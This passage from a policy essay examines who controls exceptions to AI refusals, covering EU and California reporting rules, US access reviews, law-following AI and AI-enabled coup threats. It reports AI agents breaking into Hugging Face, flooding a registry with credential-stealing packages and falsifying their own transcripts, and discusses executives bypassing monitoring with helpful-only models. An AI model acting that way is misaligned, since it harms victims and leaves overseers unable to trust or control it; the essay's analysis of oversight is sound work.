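A company must publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, though it can set different ones for the less restricted version. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days. It doesn't have to provide this access if the model is no riskier than one that has already been fully assessed.

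The Code sets separate terms for tests before release. Evaluators should get the least restricted version of the model where appropriate, and the Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. If a developer searches early and finds no qualified outside evaluators, it may proceed without them but must take the added uncertainty into account.

These terms would let an outside evaluator check Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 can't run an influence campaign alone, provided the evaluator got the helpful-only version. The evaluator still wouldn't learn who else uses that version. Under the Code, the report that a developer sends to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, must describe the versions on the market or in use and how their safeguards differ. The AI Office should therefore learn that Mythos has looser cyber classifiers than Fable, but the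 report doesn't have to name customers. The public gets at most a summary, from which the company may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its safeguards.

The Code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission expected to rely mainly on talks with companies and to use its formal powers if talks failed, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *The August Countdown*.

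Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for major disruption to critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished products and seems to cover only physical damage to property. The Commission's guidelines add cybersecurity breaches to the definition, but they don't bind the courts.

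OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials. The Act also might not apply to a model that never goes on sale in Europe. This could leave out Anthropic's Model 2, which the company had no plan to release.

### What California requires for internal use

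SB 53 deals with internal use more directly, requiring large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

The word "any" weakens the requirement. As LawAI notes, a developer has to summarise only the assessments it chooses to make, so it can limit what the state learns by looking less carefully. A company could comply without disclosing how many helpful-only models it runs or which employees use them.

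The public can't request the summaries, because the statute, reproduced by CounselStack, exempts them from California's public records law. LawAI adds that the emergency office can share incident reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government but has no authority to share the internal-use summaries. The state may therefore have a warning about a company's internal models and be unable to pass it to the federal officials best placed to act on it.

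California's duty to report "critical safety incidents" is also narrow, and New York and Illinois use the same definition. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The other covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, doubted that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in and thought the requirement to show greater catastrophic risk was the hardest to meet.

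They wrote in July, before investigators found that some of the agents had falsified their own transcripts. That finding strengthens the case that the agents used deception, but it doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's eleven months without biological classifiers would probably fall outside the definition, because the company found no harm and no model had deceived anyone. These laws didn't clearly require anyone to report the largest known failure of an exception, though it came to light anyway.

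California may widen the duty to report incidents. Executive Order N-9-26 directs state officials to recommend changes to the law, including a definition of reportable incidents that covers a loss of control like the one at OpenAI.

### Washington's part in deciding who gets access

On 2 June, the White House issued an executive order outlining a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the benchmarks for deciding which models qualify would be classified. Developers of those models would work with the government and selected "trusted partners" to protect critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not create a mandatory licence.

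Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* reports that Anthropic disabled both models worldwide within hours because it couldn't reliably check users' nationalities in real time. The order shows that someone outside a company can overrule it very quickly, but it was a blunt way to do so because it also took Mythos away from the defenders Anthropic had vetted.

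On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and told the government who was taking part. OpenAI said this shouldn't become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Early access differs from an exception to refusals, because a partner may get the new model with all its blocks in place. In both cases, though, the government influenced who could use a powerful model and published no criteria for its decision.

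Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amount to a licence. The administration still had not published its framework when he returned to the subject in Lawfare in October. In that article, *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) pointed out that nobody could tell which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

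Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but the complaint comes from both sides. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the review as involuntary preapproval. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the process "opaque, almost vibes-based". Just Security, however, argues that the order couldn't lawfully have created a mandatory permit without authority from Congress. "De facto licensing" seems to describe fairly what happened in June and July, when OpenAI waited for the government's approval before a broad launch. It is hard to judge whether the term still describes the system while the rules are secret.

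The government also helps review applications for one kind of exception, Anthropic's Specialized Access, which means someone outside the company learns who is applying. But Anthropic's published rules don't name the agency involved or explain who decides if the agency and the company disagree, so a refused applicant may not know whom to persuade.

The two reviewers have also been fighting in court. The Defense Department excluded Anthropic from parts of its supply chain after the company refused to allow Claude's use for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to LawAI. Anthropic had a formal decision to challenge, but the programme's rules give no comparable route to a testing firm that fails a joint review.

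### Proposals for outside checks

Critics and researchers have proposed remedies for several of these gaps, and others follow from the gaps themselves. They do different jobs.

| Proposal | What it would add | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants and the public could see what makes a good case | Reviewers could still apply the criteria unevenly |
| Register of exceptions | An outside official could see who has which access and which safeguards are off | The official might have no power to act, and a thief could use the register to pick targets |
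| Independent vetting | Someone without a commercial interest would approve applicants | The vetting body could be slow or favour its own country's organisations |
| Incident reporting | Outsiders would hear about failures sooner | A wrongly refused applicant would gain nothing |
| Appeals | A refused applicant would get a second opinion | Nobody appeals against a mistaken approval |

The most detailed proposals concern incident reporting. LawAI wants California to require a report whenever a model bypasses its developer's controls, a model carries out a cyberattack by itself, or someone gains unauthorised access to unreleased weights, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they considered important to public safety. This last requirement might have covered the missing biological classifiers, if Anthropic had judged their absence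 important enough.

LawAI also proposes replacing the internal-use summaries with quarterly risk reports that cover "non-public access programs". This comes close to a legal duty to account for vetted access, though developers would have to report a programme's risks and not the name of each customer. State officials could demand records and testimony, examine the systems involved and publish their findings.

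Requiring a company to report only what its own assessments reveal could give it a reason to assess less. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum standards for assessments and let companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that they aren't punished for finding problems. Periodic reports would also spare staff from writing a long account while still containing an incident.

Disclosure can also help attackers. A public list of approved organisations would show thieves whose accounts are worth stealing, and a precise description of what the classifiers miss would help people evade them. These are good reasons to keep names and technical details confidential, but not to withhold everything. A company could publish, by country, how many organisations have each tier of access, how many it refused and how often it withdrew access. An auditor or regulator could hold the names under strict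 security. Very small groups would need more care, because even a total can identify the only approved company in a small country.

Giving the names to a government creates a different problem because officials can be as secretive as companies. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration quietly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. No published rule would clearly prevent this. The think tank accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but it would require the government to disclose the restriction and let companies challenge it in court. It would perhaps also let Congress override the restriction.

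Those protections would mainly help developers. A small testing firm that lost its access would need something cheaper and faster than a lawsuit, such as an outside reviewer who could read its file and order the developer to reconsider. The reviewer might have to withhold some of the reasons for a decision, because a malicious applicant could use them to write a better application. Anthropic and OpenAI could set this up without a new law. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access decisions suggests reviewing most of them again would not cost much.

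## Are these exceptions private override keys?

The most serious charge against exceptions to refusals is that they let private companies set the law aside. On this view they are override keys. An override key is a power, held by an identifiable party, to suspend a constraint on an AI system at will. As an argument, the charge runs:

1. The developer can lift a refusal for whomever it chooses.
2. Some refusals do the work of law by stopping illegal acts.
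3. No public body authorises or reviews the choice.
4. So the developer holds a private power to suspend a legal constraint.

The argument is persuasive largely because of its claim that refusals function as law, since few people would object to a company waiving its own rules. The proposal for law-following AI is the best support for that claim.

### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that could do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent may be loyal, meaning that it consistently follows the instructions of its principal (the person it serves) for that person's benefit. Loyalty doesn't settle what the agent does when breaking the law would help its principal. A law-following agent refuses, while what the article calls an AI henchman goes ahead whenever the crime serves the principal's interests overall. A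 henchman may still look well behaved most of the time, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

A human accomplice may fear prison, have some respect for the law, or testify in exchange for a lighter sentence. An AI henchman has no selfish reason to betray its owner, who may be able to erase its memory. In one of the article's hypothetical examples, a president who is losing an election orders a military team of AI agents to assassinate her opponent. The order would be unlawful even if the courts held her immune from prosecution. Since she might never be punished, the agents' refusal would have to prevent the killing, as the threat of punishment normally would.

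O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore place legal duties on the agents themselves, without giving them rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation of the proposal, calls this the proposal's central innovation. The duties wouldn't cover every law. O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. They find the case strongest for agents that do government work, and are unsure what to require of private companies.

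The article prefers law to developers' own values partly because elected legislatures make the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) adds that law has recognised sources, clearer prohibitions than ethics, and courts that settle disputes. If AI developers are too narrow a group to choose everyone's values, they are also too narrow a group to decide alone who gets exceptions to the rules.

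But the proposal needs exceptions of its own. O'Keefe and colleagues sketch possible duties for people who develop, possess, deploy or use agents. One draft duty would forbid anyone to knowingly possess an agent that isn't law-following, "except under the following circumstances", but they leave the circumstances blank. In a footnote, they suggest defining possession as holding the model's weights. A company with a helpful-only model that can act as an agent would then break the rule unless one of the exceptions covered its reason for having the model.

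### Whether developers can exempt anyone they like

Developers can grant exceptions easily. An exception for an approved customer is often an account setting, and a developer can make a helpful-only copy for its own staff with a little extra training. Even a rule that a company writes to limit itself may not stop it from making exceptions. Claude's constitution tells it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even when Anthropic asks. But *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, points out that Anthropic told TIME its models for the US military wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution.

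Anthropic can also rewrite the constitution. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz says it is far too early to make amendments difficult, because he considers the text a second draft at best. He is probably right, but this means the constitution restrains Anthropic only as long as Anthropic leaves it unchanged.

Companies can grant these exceptions, though a defender could answer that lifting refusals is harder than this suggests. OpenAI had to train a separate model before security testers got most of what they asked for, and approved users of Mythos still meet refusals. The US government has also shown that it can shut off a model within hours. Companies are therefore limited in how precisely they can make an exception and how long they can keep it going.

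The premise is weaker when applied to any particular person. "The developer" might mean the employee who reads applications, the engineer who retrains the model or the chief executive. A key needs an identifiable holder, and the published rules for helpful-only models don't identify one. "Override key" is therefore a slightly less accurate description, but the accountability problem is more serious.

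### Whether refusals do the work of law

The premise is most convincing for agents, which are also the subject of the law-following proposal. An agent that refuses to install ransomware on a hospital's computers prevents the crime, whereas a chatbot that refuses to write the ransomware only withholds help.

Many refusals, though, block legal requests. A virologist normally breaks no law by asking how a virus adapts to new cells, and an analyst breaks none by asking how a piece of malware works. A company that refuses these questions is enforcing its own view of the risk. If it later answers them for approved researchers, it has relaxed its own rule, so the charge that it holds a private override key doesn't apply.

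A refusal that prevents a crime may not come from the law. In *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online version of the proposal, O'Keefe thought there were probably enough laws worth building into AI to matter. A commenter replied that an AI guided by human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. Today's models support the commenter's point to some extent, because their developers train them on company policies and they still refuse to deploy ransomware. But the hospital gets the same protection whether the refusal comes from a statute or a policy. The premise is true because it claims only that some refusals stop illegal acts.

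Exceptions also differ in what they remove. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) contrasts controlling agents through sanctions, such as disabling those that break the law, with designing agents that accept the law as binding. The second kind would comply even when nobody could punish it, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording. Switching off a blocking classifier leaves any such disposition in place. Helpful-only training is meant to remove the model's reluctance itself, so it comes much closer to creating a henchman. Unlike a henchman, who serves one principal, a helpful-only model will obey anyone who gains access to it.

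### The owner's consent

Penetration testing raises a more direct objection. Breaking into a company's network is normally a crime, but it usually isn't if the company asked for it. A Wisconsin statute, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite for another purpose, punishes people who take possession of data or programs "willfully, knowingly, and without authorization". If the owner has authorised the test, the last of those conditions isn't met.

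A model that refuses to help with a test break-in the owner has agreed to has mistaken a lawful act for a crime. The exception corrects that mistake without overriding any law. It is also consistent with the idea of law-following AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes the wider research field as designing AI systems to operate in accordance with legal rules, principles and methods. Those rules include consent, so an agent that refused every break-in, even with the owner's signed permission, would be misapplying the law.

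The objection works when an identifiable owner can give permission for everything the test will affect. It is weaker if the network holds other people's data or runs on another company's machines, and it fails for a pathogen that could infect the public.

A good reply to this argument is that the model can't see the signed letter unless someone supplies it, and can't easily verify it. The developer decides whose claim of consent to believe, and nobody outside the company reviews that decision. Anthropic, for example, approves the red team but not each of its tests.

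A locksmith makes the same sort of decision when a stranger asks for help getting into a house. If he believes a burglar, he has made a bad mistake, but he hasn't suspended the law against burglary. The burglar is still guilty, and the locksmith may have to answer for his carelessness. A developer that believes a dishonest tester is in much the same position. So the reply shows that developers have an unreviewed power to judge facts, which is a lesser power than setting aside the law.

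Developers still have considerable power when they decide who gets access. Very few companies offer the strongest models, so a tester whom one company refuses has few alternatives, whereas someone turned away by a locksmith can call another. One mistaken approval may give dozens of people access for many tests, while a locksmith's mistake opens one door. A developer can also wrongly disbelieve an honest tester and stop lawful work. Describing the exceptions as override keys leaves out this harm, because the criticism concerns only refusals that the company lifts.

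Leaving the decision to the model might make matters worse. Lawfare gives the example of a law-following agent that learns from crime statistics to refuse some requests from men that it would accept from women, which could amount to illegal discrimination. An agent that judges consent could also learn to distrust testers from certain countries.

One standard discussed at the workshop would treat an AI as unreasonable if it caused injury more often than all actors, human and AI, doing the same kind of thing. A court could adapt this to developers by asking whether their approvals led to more unauthorised break-ins than ordinary practice in the security industry. That would require figures on mistaken approvals, which the companies don't publish.

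### What review there is, and what the conclusion claims

It is mostly true that these exceptions get no public review. No public body routinely approves individual exceptions, and *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes models deployed inside companies as operating with little or no external scrutiny. The US government's role in Anthropic's highest security tier is a partial counterexample.

Courts might also, in effect, review an exception afterwards if victims could sue a developer for what its exempted agents did, as people can sue employers for some wrongs by their employees. Some workshop participants thought such rules could give private companies adequate incentives. Others doubted it, because insurers would pay much of the cost, and insurance doesn't seem to have improved security practices in cybersecurity, a comparable field. Victims also can't sue unless they know what happened,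 and two of the companies that Claude broke into during tests hadn't noticed.

Even if all the premises were true, the conclusion would be too strong. Suspending a legal constraint could mean making an illegal act lawful for a while, as a legislature might in an emergency, or removing a practical barrier to an act that remains illegal. AI companies can do only the second. A garage that removes a lorry's speed limiter doesn't change the speed limit, and the driver can still be fined.

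If the law required the limiter, however, removing it would be an offence. A law-following AI statute would likewise make refusals a legal requirement, so a developer that made an exception outside the statute's terms would break the law, whatever the user went on to do. At present, the law does not require most refusals.

A more accurate charge is that developers can, without outside review, remove a barrier to some acts that remain illegal. How much this matters depends on which other barriers are left. An approved customer is still bound by a contract with another company, which usually keeps a record of the customer's use. But the developer's own leaders may control the model, the record and the staff who would read it.

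### Leaders who no longer need anyone's help

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains why leaders deserve separate attention. Anyone trying to seize a country has always needed help from many people, and enough soldiers or officials can stop the attempt by refusing. Sufficiently advanced AI could do their work. The report considers AI workforces loyal to a single leader and systems with secret loyalties, and warns that a few people could get exclusive access to AI with exceptional abilities in fields such as hacking, weapons development and strategy.

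The warning about exclusive access is the most relevant to exceptions. *The coup that arrived early* applies it to Project Glasswing, in which a small coalition controlled access to abilities that the report classes as useful for a coup. The essay accepts that the intentions behind the programme seem genuine, but argues that exclusive access alone is enough to create the danger. It quotes the report's warning that chief executives or officials could demand such access by citing security or productivity.

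The argument was stronger in April than it is now, because Anthropic has since opened Mythos to individual applicants. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing advanced systems with several independent parties. Wider vetted access therefore reduces the danger they describe, though it increases the chance that some user will commit an ordinary crime.

Their argument is strongest against a model that is more powerful than anyone else's, refuses nothing and is controlled by a few people at the top of one company. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* states that senior executives at leading AI companies can use helpful-only models and bypass monitoring. The companies' published access rules neither confirm this nor rule it out.

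Developers forbid this kind of use in their written policies. *PowerBench* (2026) cites an Anthropic policy against assisting the illegitimate concentration of power. The benchmark tests whether a model's help with shifting power depends on the user's nationality, whether the user is a person or an AI agent, the language, and who would be affected. A similar test could vary whether the user runs the company that made the model. It would show whether the public model favours its maker, but it would be pointless on a helpful-only model, which should help everyone.

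### Four cases

Suppose an approved tester has a hospital's signed consent and asks Mythos for an exploit that works on the hospital's old servers. The exception that covers this request is best described as a licence. It lets a particular team do one kind of work on published conditions, and Anthropic can withdraw it. The hospital's consent makes the test lawful, while Anthropic's approval only makes the tool available. The analogy with a public licence is incomplete because a company issues the licence and hears any complaints about it.

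The same tester then notices that one of the hospital's suppliers has a weaker network and uses the model to break into it. The supplier never agreed, so this is a crime. "Licence" still describes what the developer granted, and the tester has gone beyond its terms, as a licensed driver does by speeding. The developer hasn't authorised the second break-in. If the new target appears in its logs and it does nothing, though, the tester's continued access starts to look like permission. A law-following agent could help by refusing to attack targets the hospital's consent doesn't cover, but it would need the agreed scope in its instructions to recognise them.

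In a sealed test, an evaluator asks a helpful-only model how to make a virus spread more easily. Nobody can consent to this on the public's behalf, so the argument about penetration testing doesn't justify the test. But the evaluator intends only to score the answer. The model is a test instrument, like the poison sample a laboratory keeps to check its detectors. This holds only while the people running the test control who can ask questions and where the answers go. Anthropic's setting for turning off biological classifiers stopped meeting that condition once someone applied it to outside contractors.

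The last case is an executive at an AI company who tells a helpful-only model to break into a rival's email and read its plans. The rival hasn't consented, and the break-in isn't part of a security test. A model with its refusal training should decline, and an employee given the same order could refuse, resign or call the police. The executive avoids both obstacles by using the helpful-only model. "Override key" is a fair description here, although it removes only the obstacles and the break-in is still a crime.

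The evaluator and the executive could use the same model weights, so whether a helpful-only model is a testing tool or a private override key depends on who can use it, for what purpose, and who else finds out about the use. One way to fill the blank in the draft possession rule would be to allow such models for recorded tests by named people in sealed environments, and to require separate approval for any other use.

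### The executive who can retrain the model

A sceptic could object that such rules would restrain everyone except the people who most need restraining, since whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. If the executive can have a new helpful-only model made within days, regulating the existing ones may seem pointless.

Retraining does require more than a decision, however. An executive who finds a helpful-only model already running needs only a login. Without one, the executive needs computing power, training data, access to the weights and probably some colleagues, any of whom may refuse or tell someone. If *n* colleagues must help, and each would refuse or report it with probability *q*, the chance that at least one does so is:

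1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.3, the chance is 30% with one colleague and 76% with four. These numbers are invented and somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes that the colleagues decide independently, whereas a careful executive would choose people known to be loyal.

AI may also reduce *n*. If agents can do the retraining, the executive may need no colleagues at all. The coup report makes the same argument on a larger scale. An ordinary model might refuse to take part, but it would have trouble telling the executive's request from a legitimate one, because safety staff need the same kind of retraining for their tests. A helpful-only model would comply, so each one left in service makes it easier to produce another in secret.

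Records would help even if they didn't stop the retraining. If the law required companies to register every refusal-free model with an outside body, an unregistered copy would itself be evidence of an offence, and investigators wouldn't have to prove what the executive had done with it. The executive would have to be unable to change the register, since someone who can order a retraining run can probably order a deletion too.

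O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of AI chips that would run only agents certified as law-following. If this worked, it could stop someone who already had a model's weights from running an uncertified version. The idea is speculative, and evaluators would still need some chips that ran uncertified models, which would give whoever controlled those chips a new override key.

### Who should hold the power

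The developer is the most practical choice to approve routine exceptions. Its staff know the model, can approve a tester within days and can cut off a stolen account within minutes. But they also face pressure from customers and competitors, and they can change the rules that are supposed to bind them.

The state has a better claim to decide what the law forbids, but it is the user that supporters of law-following AI worry about most. Few participants at the workshop disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters its human officials. The American president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require an AI agent to refuse to follow one. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government gives AI agents official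 power, it should verify that they will obey the law even when told not to. That check would be worthless if the government could switch off its agents' refusals.

Giving a state the power to remove access is safer than giving it the power to grant access. Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, supports an American bill that would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off a customer on request or in a crisis. The maximum fine would be around $20 million a day. He thinks a company could afford that if its alternative were not serving its model at all, so court orders and other pressure, such as export controls, would matter more. A government with only this power couldn't order a model to break the law, but it could still punish a company it disliked, or cut off hospitals and banks along with a suspect.

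Joint control would require both the company and the state to agree before anyone lifted a refusal, so either could block the other. It would protect people poorly when both want the same thing, as they may in a military contract that brings the company money and gives the state a more compliant model. The people that model might harm would have no say in the decision.

For exceptions like these, a court would be a better second party than another government department. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge could change how every law-following agent reads the law. They suggest panels of district judges chosen at random from around the country, modelled on the three-judge panels that hear certain election cases. A similar panel could decide whether to lift refusals on agents that act for the government, but this process would be far too slow for a two-person firm that wants to test a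 client's website.

The remaining option is to give the power to nobody. No official or executive could then misuse it, but evaluators couldn't measure what a stolen model might do, and owners couldn't use the best models to test their own networks. If agents refused every illegal act, the law would also come close to what scholars call perfect enforcement. Lawfare notes that people often resent this even when they approve of the law, as drivers do with automated traffic cameras. O'Keefe and colleagues think that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop. That supports leaving people some room to break the law, but it hardly justifies letting AI companies choose who gets it.

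Different parties should therefore control different exceptions. A company can reasonably approve security work that the system's owner has consented to, if an outsider can hear appeals. It can run its own tests with helpful-only models if an outside body keeps the register. A government agency that wants its AI agents to refuse less should have to persuade both the company and a court. Nobody should be able to approve an executive's private use of a helpful-only model.
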